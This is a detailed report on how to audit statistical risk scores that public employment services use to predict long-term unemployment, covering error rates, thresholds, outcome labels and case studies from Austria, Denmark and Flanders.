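# Auditing automated risk prediction for long-term unemployment: methods, findings and limits

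## Long-term unemployment scores and what an audit of them asks

A public employment service is the state agency that registers jobseekers, advises them and allots training, wage subsidies and other support. Most people who register with one leave unemployment within a year. *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 15.2 per cent of 643,690 unemployment spells in a sample of German records for 2010 to 2016 lasted more than twelve months. Those long spells do the most damage to income and health, and are a main cause of lasting poverty. A service would therefore like to know, on the day someone registers, whether that person will be unemployed for that long. It can't give everyone intensive help. In Greece, for example, the average counsellor had 665 clients in May 2024, according to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*.

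Several countries therefore use a risk score, which is a statistical model's estimate of the chance, from 0 to 1, that a jobseeker will become long-term unemployed. The employment service uses the score to decide whom to call in early, whom to send on a course and whom to leave alone. An audit checks how the score works in practice, how often it is wrong and whom its errors harm.

### From registration to a service group

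When a jobseeker registers, online or at an office, the service gathers facts about them, such as age, education, last job and earlier spells of unemployment. The first version of the Dutch tool, the Work Profiler, used 20 items, which its developers had selected from 550. The Flemish tool uses more than 400 characteristics. A model then turns these facts into a score. The model is fitted to the records of earlier jobseekers, whose outcomes the service already knows. The recorded fact it learns to predict, such as twelve months of registered unemployment, is called the outcome label.

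A score has no effect until officials set a threshold above which a jobseeker counts as high risk. The model doesn't determine this threshold, and officials can choose it in two quite different ways.

One way to set a cut-off is to fix a level of risk, and Flanders uses several such cut-offs. Its tool estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months, so the risk is the chance of still being out of work after that time. Jobseekers are in the red group if their risk is above 65 per cent, orange if it is above 50 and up to 65, yellow if it is above 35 and up to 50, and green if it is 35 or below. People whose records are too incomplete to score go into a black group. The OECD reports that counsellors contact the red and black groups first and the others as capacity allows.

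The other way to select people is to rank them by predicted risk and work down the list. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) describes how Kentucky did this. Each new claimant got a number from 1 to 20, where 20 marked the 5 per cent with the highest predicted risk. The state called the 20s to a mandatory training programme, then the 19s if money remained, and so on until the budget ran out. In a recession, a fixed cut-off flags more people, whereas a ranking flags the same number and the level of risk at which a person gets flagged rises.

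The last step usually involves a person. Dutch counsellors may change a jobseeker's group after talking to them, and in Norway a counsellor has to confirm the computer's suggestion before it takes effect.

Profiling means sorting jobseekers into service groups, and a risk score is one way to do it. In rule-based profiling, the service applies set criteria, such as an age limit or a level of education, to everyone. Greece has done this since 2018, using a questionnaire of about 30 questions to place people in one of five groups. In caseworker profiling, a counsellor judges how hard it will be for the person to find a job. Statistical profiling uses a risk score. Many services combine the three.

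Anyone can read a rule, a counsellor can notice something that no register holds, and a model can weigh dozens of factors together and find patterns that a counsellor would miss. But a model needs good records, and its reasoning can be hard to follow. People tend to forget that rules and counsellors also make errors, and hardly anybody counts those errors. Junquera and Kern (2024), who tested the rules used in Catalonia against statistical models, remark that services seldom check whether such rules predict anything. An audit that finds faults in a model therefore does not show that the service would do better without it.

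### Three decades of scores

US states began scoring new unemployment claimants in the 1990s under a national scheme, the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system. Their models predicted whether a claimant would use up their unemployment benefit, but not very well. Van Landeghem and colleagues report the results of the last large comparison on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The best state models reached about 0.25 and the worst fell below 0.1. If 20 per cent of all claimants exhaust their benefits, then among the fifth of claimants ranked most at risk, 40 per cent would do so with a model at 0.25 and 28 per cent with a model at 0.1.

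Australia was profiling unemployed people by the late 1990s. *A Danish Profiling System* (2004) set out a statistical model for people in their first months of unemployment. Two years later, Suoniemi, Moisala and Uusitalo built one for Finland's labour ministry, using data on people who had lost their jobs in 1998. In *Statistical profiling of long-term unemployment*, they sorted these people into five risk groups and looked up how long they had stayed unemployed. The average was 25 days in the lowest group and 336 in the highest, so the model did separate people, at least on average. The Dutch developed the Work Profiler between 2007 and 2010, tried it in some regions from 2011 and took it nationwide in 2015.

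Later tools used machine learning. In 2014, Denmark introduced a digital tool that combined a voluntary questionnaire with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no splits that an algorithm derived from past cases. Ligebehandlingsnævnet (2022), the Danish board that hears discrimination complaints, describes the tool in a ruling. The Flemish service uses a random forest, which averages many such trees. The Estonian service uses gradient boosting, which adds small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

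These methods outperform the older regressions, but not by enough to eliminate errors. Kern and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the German records. To measure how well each ranked people, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen spell that became long-term scored higher than a randomly chosen spell that didn't. Random scores would give 0.5. Their models achieved between 0.69 and 0.77, similar to the results other countries have reported for their models.

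Surveys don't show clearly which employment services run such scores in 2026, because they lump different tools together. In the OECD's survey of spring 2023, 78 per cent of services had a profiling tool, and roughly one in six had one that used AI. The European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026) reports that 63 per cent use AI for profiling or job matching, so a service that only matches CVs to vacancies would count. The full survey behind that figure, by Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues (2026), asked 32 European services how digital their profiling was. Estonia's is entirely digital, and those of Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden are mostly so. Eighteen services mix digital and in-person steps. Czechia, Finland, Hungary and Romania still profile face to face, although Finland expects to introduce an AI tool in 2027.

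An employment service can be digital without scoring jobseekers. The OECD's *Harnessing the potential of digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence* lists Flanders and Wallonia in Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal as using statistical profiling. Sweden belongs on the list too, since its employment service tells jobseekers that a statistical tool contributes to their assessment, and so does Croatia, where counsellors decide with statistical help. Outside Europe, Kern and colleagues list Australia, New Zealand and the United States among the countries that use, test or have evaluated such models. Austria does not belong on the list. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) records that a court ruled in September 2025 that AMAS, the Austrian service's system for estimating jobseekers' chances of re-employment,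 was lawful, but the service had deleted it long before and did not want to bring it back.

### Help the worst off, or help the middle

Even if the score is as good as possible, the employment service still has to decide which scores should lead to help, and countries have made opposite choices.

Most employment services direct help to the jobseekers with the highest risk scores. *Statistical profiling in public employment services*, by Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, gives the standard reason, which is that intensive support is expensive and profiling lets a service keep it for the people most likely to need it. Money spent on someone who would soon have found a job anyway is wasted. The Dutch service, for example, gives high-risk jobseekers an early interview with a counsellor, while the rest use online services and meet a counsellor only if they are still unemployed after six months.

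The alternative is to concentrate spending on people with middling prospects and spend less on those at either end. The reasoning is that people with good prospects don't need a course, and a course may not be enough for people with very poor prospects, so the money should go where it might change the outcome. AMAS would have worked this way. A current example is the Swedish programme Prepare and match, in which outside providers help people find work or education. The Swedish Public Employment Service's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* explains that the tool has three possible results: the person is too close to the labour market for the programme, is suitable for it, or needs deeper support, which the service then looks into itself. An employment officer makes the overall assessment, taking the tool's result into account.

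The argument for focusing support on people at medium risk assumes that they benefit most from it. That may be true, but a risk score can't show it, because the model predicts who will stay unemployed, not who will benefit from which support. This focus may also be unfair. If employers have long turned away certain groups, those groups will have high risk scores, and a service that spends little on high-risk people will spend little on them.

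The effect of a scoring error also depends on which of the two strategies the service uses. Suppose a woman's real risk of long-term unemployment is 40 per cent but her score is 70. If the service supports everybody above 60, she gets help she needed less than others did, and someone else loses a place. If it supports people between 30 and 60, the error puts her above the range and she loses help that was meant for her. If a man's real risk is 70 per cent but his score is 40, the first service overlooks him, while the second offers him a course meant for people at lower risk.

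Kern and colleagues make the same point about sex. The Austrian model rated women's short-term job prospects as worse than those of otherwise similar men. With the same model, a policy of helping people with the worst prospects would have raised women's chances of getting extensive support, while a policy of helping people with middling prospects could have lowered them.

The effect of a flag also depends on whether people want the "help" that follows. A voluntary course is an opportunity, but Kentucky's training was compulsory, so a person flagged by mistake lost time to it. The Danish Institute for Human Rights argued before Ligebehandlingsnævnet that being flagged stigmatised people and exposed them to extra demands, and that they could lose their benefits if they didn't turn up. The labour market agency argued that being flagged was positive special treatment.

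### Counting the errors

Suppose an employment service scores 1,000 newly registered jobseekers and flags the 100 with the highest scores, because its programme has room for 100 people. Over the following year, 150 of the 1,000 become long-term unemployed, including 40 of those flagged.

| | Flagged as high risk | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Became long-term unemployed | 40 | 110 | 150 |
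| Found work in time | 60 | 790 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The people are invented, but the proportions are realistic: the share who become long-term unemployed is close to the German figure, and flagging the top tenth is one of the policies that Kern and colleagues tried. A "positive" here and in what follows is a person flagged as high risk, whether or not the flag is good news for them. The table yields these measures:

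- The base rate is the share of a group that does become long-term unemployed: 150 of 1,000, or 15 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share flagged among those who found work in time: 60 of 850, or 7 per cent.
- The false negative rate is the share not flagged among those who became long-term unemployed: 110 of 150, or 73 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who became long-term unemployed: 40 of 100, or 40 per cent.
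- Accuracy is the share of everyone whom the service sorted correctly: 40 plus 790, or 83 per cent.

The same 60 wrongly flagged people appear in two of these. Set against everyone who found work, they are a mere 7 per cent. Set against everyone flagged, they are 60 per cent. A ministry could quote the first figure and a critic the second, and neither would be lying. (The vocabulary is a trap as well. "Sensitivity" normally means the share of true cases that a test catches, here 40 of 150, but Van Landeghem and colleagues use it for what is called precision here.)

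The false negative rate of 73 per cent is high, but part of it comes from the shortage of places. With 100 places and 150 people who need one, even a perfect model would miss 50 of them, or 33 per cent, and only a bigger programme could lower that figure. A lottery for the 100 places would catch about 15 and miss 135, or 90 per cent. The model's rate is therefore about 17 percentage points lower than a lottery's and 40 points higher than a perfect model's.

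Services like to publish accuracy, but it is the least useful of the five figures. The model in the table is 83 per cent accurate. A service that flagged nobody would be 85 per cent accurate, because it would be right about the 850 people who found work, but it would help no one. Accuracy can also fall as a service reaches more of the people it is looking for. If the service flagged 250 people instead of 100, and 75 of those flags were right, the false negative rate would drop from 73 to 50 per cent. The service would reach 35 more of the people it is looking for, but there would be 175 false positives and accuracy would fall to 75 per cent.

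An accuracy figure means very little without the base rate. The OECD reports that 95 per cent of the Estonian tool's predictions are correct. That may be an excellent result, but if only one person in twenty experiences the outcome, predicting that nobody will would be just as accurate. The 66 per cent reported for the Flemish model is far lower but more informative, because Van Landeghem and colleagues compare it with the 50 per cent that a lottery would have achieved and the 58 per cent from flagging people with little education.

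### What an audit has to settle

The questions come in an order, since a wrong answer to an early one can spoil the later ones.

Auditors start by checking whether the system matches its description, because published accounts can conflict. According to an OECD review written for Bulgaria, the Flemish tool uses data on what jobseekers click on the employment service's website. According to another OECD review, written for Greece, the prototype used these data, but the service dropped them from the final version because they were incomplete. An auditor who tested the wrong version would get results that might not apply to the tool in use.

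An audit next examines the outcome label the model is trained to predict, which differs by country: more than six months of unemployment in Flanders, more than twelve in the Netherlands, and a move into work within twelve months in Ireland. A person who gives up looking for work may count as a success under one label and a failure under another. If the label is wrong, every entry in a table like the one above is wrong too, including the predictions that appear correct.

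It makes sense to ask who bears the errors only after this step. The auditor draws up the same table separately for women and men, migrants and natives, and older and younger people, and compares the rates. The most important rate to compare depends on what a flag leads to. Kern and colleagues regard a flag as a way into support, so they compare false negative rates, the share of people in need whom the model does not flag. The Flemish audit compared false positive rates, which matter more where a flag brings obligations.

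Error rates depend on the threshold, so an auditor must also check whether the scores are calibrated within groups, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same real risk in every group. Among people given a risk of 30 per cent, for example, about 30 in 100 migrants and about 30 in 100 natives should become long-term unemployed. If calibration fails, the same threshold represents different real risks for different groups, and a counsellor who takes the scores at face value will be misled about some clients more than others.

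Someone flagged as at risk may get an appointment with a counsellor that week, but the counsellor may overrule the flag, the course may have no free places, or the course may not work. Van Landeghem and colleagues distinguish profiling, or sorting people by risk, from targeting, or deciding what to do with them. They point out that a model's being good at profiling is no evidence that targeting helps anyone. To find out whether it does, an auditor has to track what support people received, if any, and what work they found afterwards.

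## Getting access and checking the documents against the code

An auditor can test only what the employment service lets them see, and most outsiders see very little. *Variational Bayes survival analysis for unemployment modelling* (2021) presents a forecasting model that sorted jobseekers with 76 per cent accuracy. The model could not be tested against the tools already in use, because privacy rules blocked access to other countries' records and the services hadn't published their algorithms. The paper instead compares its 76 per cent with reported figures such as Denmark's 66 per cent. Those figures describe different people in different labour markets, so the comparison can't show which model is better.

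### Five levels of access

The table lists five levels of access an auditor might get. The levels aren't strictly cumulative, since an auditor may watch caseworkers at work without ever seeing the code.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can test | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published documents | Whether the descriptions agree with each other, and which error figures the service leaves out | Whether the descriptions fit the running system |
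| Coefficients or decision rules | How the result changes when one fact about a person changes | How often the result is wrong |
| Scores with later outcomes | Error rates and calibration, overall and by group | Why the errors arise, and whether another model would make fewer |
| Code and training data | Whether the documents describe the real model, and what happens if the auditor refits it with other inputs or another threshold | What caseworkers do with the result |
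| Operational use | What caseworkers see, when they overrule it and what they then offer | Whether the score was right |

An auditor who has a model's coefficients can see how much each characteristic changes a person's score. AMAS, the Austrian system, used logistic regression. It added up the coefficients for the characteristics that applied to a person and turned the sum *s* into a probability of finding work, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a high score meant a low risk. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that being a woman took 0.14 off the sum in an example model that the service made public.

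If AMAS estimates a man's short-term chance of finding work at 66 per cent, he just qualifies for the group with good prospects. His coefficients add up to 0.663. For a woman with an otherwise identical record, the model subtracts 0.14, which lowers her chance to 63 per cent and puts her in the middle group. The same subtraction lowers a 95 per cent chance by less than one percentage point. Anyone with the coefficients can work this out without seeing jobseekers' files, and researchers have also used them to rebuild the model. But the arithmetic can't show whether 63 per cent is the right figure for women like her.

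An auditor can make most comparisons between groups using a file with one row per person, containing the person's score, later outcome and a few characteristics. An employment service that wants to keep its code secret can still provide this file. The auditor needs the code and training data to check whether the model is the one the service describes, and whether a small change would have made it better.

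### What documents established in Austria

Allhutter and colleagues had only documents to work with. They chose eight, dated between December 2017 and August 2019. Two were papers by Synthesis, the company that developed AMAS. The others were a report by the court of auditors, a ministry paper on labour market targets, a report by the ombudsman board, and the answers to inquiries from a member of parliament, the equal treatment ombud and the digital rights group Epicenter.works.

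They used these to reconstruct much of the system. AMAS estimated a person's chance of having at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within 7 months, and their chance of having at least 180 days within 24 months. It used a separate model for each outcome in each of four populations (people with a full work record, people with a fragmented one, people with a "migration background" and young adults) at each of twelve points during a spell of unemployment, for a total of 96 models.

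Synthesis published performance figures for only nine groups of people. Some of these groups, such as jobseekers in Salzburg, didn't correspond to any of the 96 models. Even without any data, outsiders could see that there was no figure for people with a migration background at the start of their unemployment, when a first classification can most affect their support.

The documents also contradicted each other on how the thresholds were set. In its first paper, Synthesis said it had used a formula, choosing the thresholds that maximized the sum of the model's accuracy among people who found work and its accuracy among people who did not. The employment service later told the equal treatment ombud that it had chosen thresholds so that errors would be concentrated in the middle group, whose members kept full support. That is a defensible policy choice, but the two methods usually produce different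 thresholds, and only the code or the developers' records could show which one the service had used.

Almost all the published figures were for precision. In this report's terms, between 81 and 91 per cent of the people AMAS put in the high-risk group did not find lasting work, and between 80 and 84 per cent of those it put in the low-risk group did. Allhutter and colleagues show that a model can have high precision and still miss most of the people who become long-term unemployed. In their illustration, recast here for people flagged as high risk, 30 people in a hundred become long-term unemployed. One model flags 30 people, 24 of them correctly. Another flags 10, 8 of them correctly. Both have a precision of 80 per cent, but the first misses 6 of the 30 people who become long-term unemployed and the second misses 22. A developer who can move the threshold can therefore often reach a respectable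 precision just by flagging fewer people.

Documents couldn't show how many people AMAS missed, whether it missed more women than men, or how the service had collected and cleaned its data. They also couldn't show what caseworkers would do with the result, because the system was still in its test phase. Documents do show how a service defends a tool. *The politics of algorithmic profiling of unemployed* (2025) uses Danish documents from 2014 to 2022 to study this, and sorts the arguments by whether they concern accuracy, efficiency, equity, privacy or discretion.

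Auditors without access to a system can still send written questions. Much of the useful Austrian material existed only because somebody had asked for it. Synthesis's first paper had nothing on how caseworkers would use the system. After the equal treatment ombud sent 20 questions and Epicenter.works sent eight, Synthesis published a second paper, which described the algorithm as a "second opinion".

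### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The ombudsman board answered doubts about what the Austrian model left out by quoting a success rate of 80 to 85 per cent. An OECD comparison then listed the Austrian figure as "accuracy", and Allhutter and colleagues could not tell whether it was really precision. Gallagher and Griffin (2023), in *(in) Accuracy in Algorithmic Profiling of the Unemployed*, found the same problem almost everywhere when they reviewed the accuracy rates reported for thirteen systems in OECD countries, which ranged from 60 to 86 per cent. The reports they examined didn't split the errors into false positives and false negatives, or state what sample and period the rates covered.

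They used a British trial from 2013 to show what full reporting would look like. The Department for Work and Pensions scored 1,085 unemployed people and followed them for twelve months, during which 91 became long-term unemployed. The table gives the results for two thresholds. The last four rows can be calculated from the counts.

| | Top 8 per cent flagged | Top 30 per cent flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
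| Flagged, became long-term unemployed | 29 | 64 |
| Flagged, found work in time | 58 | 262 |
| Not flagged, became long-term unemployed | 62 | 27 |
| Not flagged, found work in time | 936 | 732 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 73% |
| Precision | 33% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 68% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 6% | 26% |

Gallagher and Griffin suspect that many official accuracy rates are really the share of long-term unemployed people that the tool identifies. When the tool flags the top 30 per cent, that share is 70 per cent, and the 262 false positives don't affect it.

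They are right that the separate error rates should be published, but calling the British tool "operationally useless" goes too far. Filling the 87 places in the first column at random would have reached about 7 of the people at risk, and the tool reached 29. Whether that is worth 58 wrong flags depends on how much a wrong flag harms the person who gets it.

They are also inconsistent in a way they themselves criticize. For Britain, they count wrong flags per correct flag and get two at the lower threshold and four at the higher. For an earlier Danish tool, the Job Barometer, they report "roughly two errors" per correct prediction, but that figure also counts the people the tool missed. Their Danish counts are 270,953 correct flags, 171,291 wrong flags and 346,270 people missed, which gives about 0.6 wrong flags per correct one by the British method. Readers can detect the inconsistency only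 because the counts were printed. The minimum standard should therefore be to report all four counts (these three plus the people correctly left unflagged) for each threshold in use, with the dates and the sample they come from.

### The Danish audit

The Danish audit went further than the Austrian study because the auditors could compare the documentation with code. In *Auditing Risk Prediction of Long-Term Unemployment*, Seidelin, Moreau and colleagues (2022) examined the tool that the Danish labour market agency offers on its website Jobnet, focusing on how the agency had implemented the algorithm in practice. They worked in dialogue with the agency, following the model of cooperative audits, in which the auditor and the system's owner work together. They reported four findings.

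The first problem was that the formal documentation did not match the code for tuning the model. During tuning, developers choose settings such as how many splits a decision tree may have, or how heavily to weigh a missed case against a false alarm. These settings affect who gets flagged. Errors in the documentation don't affect how the tool runs, so nobody has a reason to notice them. Everyone who relies on the documentation, including lawyers and members of parliament, is then discussing a slightly different model from the one in use.

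The second finding was that the model relies on a subjective input, the jobseeker's guess of how long it will take to find work. The guess is the most important factor in the model, according to an agency note of January 2020 that Ligebehandlingsnævnet quotes in its ruling on the tool. The agency also told the board that anyone who expected to need more than six months went straight into the risk group, whatever their age or work history. For these people the statistical model adds nothing, because the caseworker just gets back their questionnaire answer.

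A subjective input can still predict well, because a person may know about a job offer or an illness that isn't recorded in any register. But confidence varies between people with the same prospects, and answers may change once people learn that a pessimistic one leads to extra meetings. The tool also can't score people who don't fill in the questionnaire. About half of newly unemployed people chose not to, so an audit of the scores covers only the other half.

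Third, the auditors found that the algorithm used "origin" to make its predictions. The agency sorted people into five categories: Danish, Western immigrant, non-Western immigrant, descendant of Western immigrants and descendant of non-Western immigrants. The tool used origin for people who expected to find work within six months or answered "don't know". The Danish Institute for Human Rights calculated that of the 20.4 per cent whom the tool flagged as at risk, 9.2 per cent were flagged because of their origin. If both figures are shares of everyone scored, origin accounts for almost half of all flags. The institute took the 9.2 per cent to be people who had expected to find work within six months, but the agency replied that the group also included those who had answered "don't know".

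Fourth, the documentation neglected the implications of using personal characteristics to predict employment. The employment ministry had written legal memos on origin and age, and the agency's January 2020 note promised to monitor performance separately by sex, age and origin, so that the tool would not become less precise, and so more unfair, for women than for men. But the memos covered only whether the agency may use a characteristic, and monitoring can show only whether performance gets worse over time. Neither justifies treating someone differently because of a flag that rests partly on where their parents were born.

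### What the Danish papers disagree about

Other public papers on the Danish tool show how hard it is to establish from descriptions how a model treats a single input. *Klage til Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2020), Institut for Menneskerettigheder's complaint against the tool, summarises an agency guide from September 2019. The guide counted Western and non-Western immigrants and descendants of non-Western immigrants as high risk, and descendants of Western immigrants as low risk, along with Danes. The agency's note four months later listed Western immigrants and descendants of both groups as high risk, but no longer listed non-Western immigrants. The change may be real, since the agency updated the model in December 2019. It may also be a drafting error, which someone with the saved model could check in minutes.

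The documents are similarly inconsistent about what "origin" measures. In *Notits om begrebet ”herkomst” i profilafklaringsværktøjet ift. databeskyttelsesforordningen* (2019), the state's legal adviser, Kammeradvokaten, described it as country of birth only, with no role for citizenship. But the national statistics office's definition, which the agency followed and the complaint quotes, uses the parents' citizenship. The agency told the board that country of birth was not part of the tool, apparently because the model received only the broader categories. The legal adviser also listed Australia among the Western countries but, a few pages later, gave people born in Australia as an example of non-Western immigrants.

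An auditor needs the training data to check one claim in the legal note. Kammeradvokaten argued that removing origin would substantially weaken the tool's predictions because origin was highly significant statistically. Significance doesn't establish this, because in a large dataset a highly significant input can improve predictions only slightly, and other inputs, such as earlier income, may carry much of the same information. The note gives no error figures for a model without origin, so the auditor would have to refit the model without it and count the errors again.

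The audit appeared in January 2022. In April the board ruled that "origin", as the tool used it, fell outside the legal ban on discrimination by ethnic origin, so the agency could keep using it. The board based its decision on the parties' letters and their attachments, the last of them from February 2021. It did not consider the audit's findings, and nobody had given it the tuning code.

### Working with the agency or against it

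A cooperative audit can give auditors material that outsiders would probably never get, such as tuning code, and access to people who can explain it. But the auditors lose some independence, because the agency can steer them towards certain questions, decide whom they meet, and withdraw if it dislikes the audit's direction. Auditors can still cooperate without approving of the tool. In *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers*, a news item featuring the later co-author Naja Holten Møller, the University of Copenhagen had pointed out that the agency rolled out its tool despite criticism from several data law experts.

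Another Danish study shows the benefits and drawbacks of cooperating with the organisations being studied. In *Algoritmer til beslutningsstøtte i det offentlige*, Flügge, Møller and colleagues (2022) examined ASTA, a commercial tool that sorts jobseekers into low, medium and high risk, in the municipality of Lyngby-Taarbæk. They took inspiration from cooperative audits but said that their study was not an audit. They held 16 interviews with four caseworkers, chosen by the job centre's management, and watched them work for ten hours. The vendor, Schultz, answered questions throughout and commented on drafts. To protect the caseworkers, the researchers left out their names and let them read the finished draft before management did.

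In return they got the full list of 50 inputs, which they printed. The list leaves out origin but includes whether the person is a Nordic citizen and whether the caseworkers' notes mention an interpreter, and either could partly stand in for origin. Other inputs include the longitude of the person's home and whether they accept text messages from the job centre.

The interviews revealed a fault that nobody would find by reading the code. ASTA scored people in each of their first four weeks, partly on how often they had updated their job-search log. Many people only learned that they had to keep a log at a meeting a couple of weeks in, so their first two or three scores depended partly on a task they didn't yet know about. The caseworkers and their managers did not know how accurate the tool was. The researchers couldn't tell them, and drew no conclusion about whether ASTA predicted better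 than caseworkers did.

The Institute for Human Rights instead took an adversarial approach. It needed nobody's permission, chose its own question and could force a reply. When it presented its drawing of the decision tree, the agency objected that the drawing was wrong and, in correcting it, explained which answers led straight to a flag. But an agency defending itself has reason to disclose only what helps its case. A discrimination board also judges whether a practice is lawful, and a tool can be lawful even if it makes many mistakes.

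Independent auditors, like Allhutter and colleagues, avoid both dependence on the agency and litigation, but without a right to demand material they can use only what is public. The best arrangement would be an independent auditor with a legal right to the code and data. Where no such right exists, cooperation with the agency is probably the better choice for technical questions, if both sides agree in writing beforehand that the auditor picks the samples and the interviewees, that the agency may correct facts but not conclusions, and that the auditor may publish regardless of the result.

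### What to request and what to look for

- Ask for every dated version of the documentation and a log of changes to the model. Look for groups that move in or out of the high-risk category without an entry in the log.
- Ask for the training and tuning code together with the saved model now in use. Run the code and check that it reproduces the saved model, then compare inputs, settings and outcome label with the documentation.
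- Ask for the full list of inputs, with a definition, a source and the share of missing values for each. Look for inputs that the documentation omits or defines in two ways, and for inputs that could stand in for a protected attribute.
- Ask for the coefficients or decision rules of every model, since a published example may not be typical. Count the models and see which ones have no performance figures.
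- Ask who chose the threshold, when and why. Compare the answer with the code and with the share of people the tool flags in practice.
- Ask for a file of scores, flags, outcomes, dates and model versions, with one row per person. Recalculate the published accuracy from it, and find out whether "accuracy" meant accuracy.
- Ask for the four counts by sex, age, origin and disability. Where the agency says it monitors subgroups, ask for the results of that monitoring.
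- Ask for any test of the model with and without its sensitive inputs. Be wary of a claim that an input is indispensable if no error figures come with it.
- Ask for legal notes and impact assessments, and check their dates against the launch. In Denmark the agency was still preparing its data protection assessment in November 2019, about four years after the tool went into operation.
- Ask to see the caseworkers' screen, their instructions and a record of the cases in which they disagreed with the score. Look for consequences that arrive before any human judgement. In Lyngby-Taarbæk caseworkers had the final say, but ASTA had already determined whether the job centre called a person in after four to six weeks or after six to eight.

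## Deciding what counts as long-term unemployment

An auditor who has a file of risk scores and later outcomes can quickly count the wrong scores by comparing the two. But the outcomes record only whether each person met an administrative definition of long-term unemployment, which varies by country. The auditor cannot identify wrong outcomes from the file alone, because it contains nothing to check them against.

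### The labels in use

German law counts people as long-term unemployed after more than a year of continuous unemployment. Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023) explain in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* that illness and other interruptions of up to six weeks don't break this continuity, and neither does taking part in one of the employment service's programmes. According to Kern and colleagues, Australia and Italy also use a twelve-month threshold.

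In early 2018, the Flemish tool's developers were testing a version that scored people 35 days after they became unemployed and predicted whether they would be in work exactly 180 days later, on day 215. Anyone not in work on that day counted as a failure.

AMAS had two targets: 90 days of work within seven months and 180 days within 24 months. To compare these with the other labels, the table counts people who miss a target as long-term unemployed. It applies all four labels to five invented people, and "yes" means the person counts as long-term unemployed.

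| What happens over two years | Germany | Flanders | Austria, 7 months | Austria, 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds a permanent job after eight months | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starts a job after one month, loses it after 100 days, finds no other | No, then yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unemployed for 11 months, works for two, unemployed for 11 more | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the register after five months to care for a parent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
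| Finds a permanent job after 17 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No two columns are the same. The seven-month Austrian label requires 90 days of work within seven months of registering. A job that lasts only 90 days is enough if it starts early, but anyone who starts a job more than about four months after registering misses the target, even if the job is permanent. Under the 24-month label, a person can be out of work for three-quarters of the time and still count as a success.

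The share of people counted as failures also differs between labels. In the German records, 15 per cent of spells became long-term. For people who became unemployed in 2016, the Flemish tool predicted an average 53 per cent chance of being in work on day 215, which implies that nearly half would not be. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested a reconstruction of AMAS on 678 jobseekers under 25 in Vienna, and about 66 per cent missed the seven-month target. The people and the years also differ, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

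The rate of long-term unemployment also depends on whether researchers count spells or people. Bach and colleagues count spells, because a service would score people every time they registered. The 303,724 people in their data had about two spells each, and 26.1 per cent of these people had at least one long-term spell, well above the percentage of spells that became long-term. The person in the table who works for two months between two spells of 11 months adds two successes to the German data, despite being unemployed for 22 of 24 months.

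Any yes-or-no label creates a sharp break at the cut-off. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), which uses the twelve-month label for Germany, sets the value of supporting someone at 1 if their unemployment lasts at least that long and 0 otherwise. On this scale, helping someone who would be unemployed for 11 months has no value, and helping someone who would be unemployed for 13 months has the same value as helping someone who would be unemployed for four years.

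### Leaving the register without a job

As Bach and colleagues point out, a spell of registered unemployment can end because the person found work or because they stopped dealing with the employment service. Both count as success under the German label if they happen within a year, so someone who gives up looking after eight months gets the same label as someone who found a job. So does someone who falls ill for three months, because an interruption of more than six weeks ends the spell.

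The Flemish label has the opposite fault. The service uses 33 codes for a jobseeker's status, and the codes for illness, ordinary deregistration and a return to education all count as not being in work. The label therefore includes people who gave up looking, but it also counts a 20-year-old who has gone back to university as a failure to find work, so the model learns to rate people like her as at risk. Kern and colleagues summarise the Flemish outcome as unemployment lasting more than six months, but an auditor who relied on that summary would not expect the label to include students.

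VDAB's *Periodieke rapportering BWIT maart 2026* (2026), a report by the Flemish employment service, follows 3,715 jobseekers who were nearing the end of their benefits. Of these, 24 per cent had left unemployment for work and 8 per cent had left in some other way, so a label that counted every exit as a success would have misclassified about a quarter of the exits. People about to lose their benefits aren't typical jobseekers, and the share of exits that are not into work may be lower for others.

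The German studies don't break exits down by destination, so they can't show whether women or migrants leave the register without a job more often than others. There is reason to expect differences between groups, because people on benefits generally have to stay registered to keep them, while people without benefits lose little by leaving. In Flanders, only 59 per cent of those who became unemployed in 2016 were fully entitled to benefits. Another 18 per cent were still in the waiting period for benefits, and 19 per cent had registered voluntarily. School-leavers, recent immigrants and people returning after years of caring for relatives are less likely to have built up an entitlement, so a label based on the register probably overstates their success in finding work the most.

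Even a single agency may use two definitions of long-term unemployment. Official Flemish statistics restart the count of time unemployed after three months of work, or after illness or a training course lasting at least three months. The profiling tool restarted the count after only 28 days of work, and training did not affect it. About 10 per cent of the people the tool counted as new jobseekers in 2016 were already long-term unemployed in the official statistics. An auditor who compared the tool's base rate with the official rate would find a mismatch caused by the definitions rather than the model.

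### Short and insecure jobs

Among the young jobseekers in Vienna, women did better than men on the seven-month label. The proportions Achterhold and colleagues report imply that about 40 per cent of the women reached 90 days of work, compared with 30 per cent of the men. The researchers warn that the difference could be due to women taking more short-term jobs. If so, the label would make women's prospects look better than they are, and a model trained on it would place more women in the group with good prospects, which gets less support.

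The Vienna sample is small, but AMAS's coefficients for young adults are consistent with its result. Being a woman raised young adults' estimated chance of finding work, but lowered it in the example model that the service published for adults. Caring obligations, which AMAS counted only for women, lowered it by far more. The service also didn't apply the 24-month target to young adults, so they had no second label to balance the seven-month one. Achterhold and colleagues did not test whether short jobs explain the difference. Someone with full employment records could test this by counting the days each person worked over two years.

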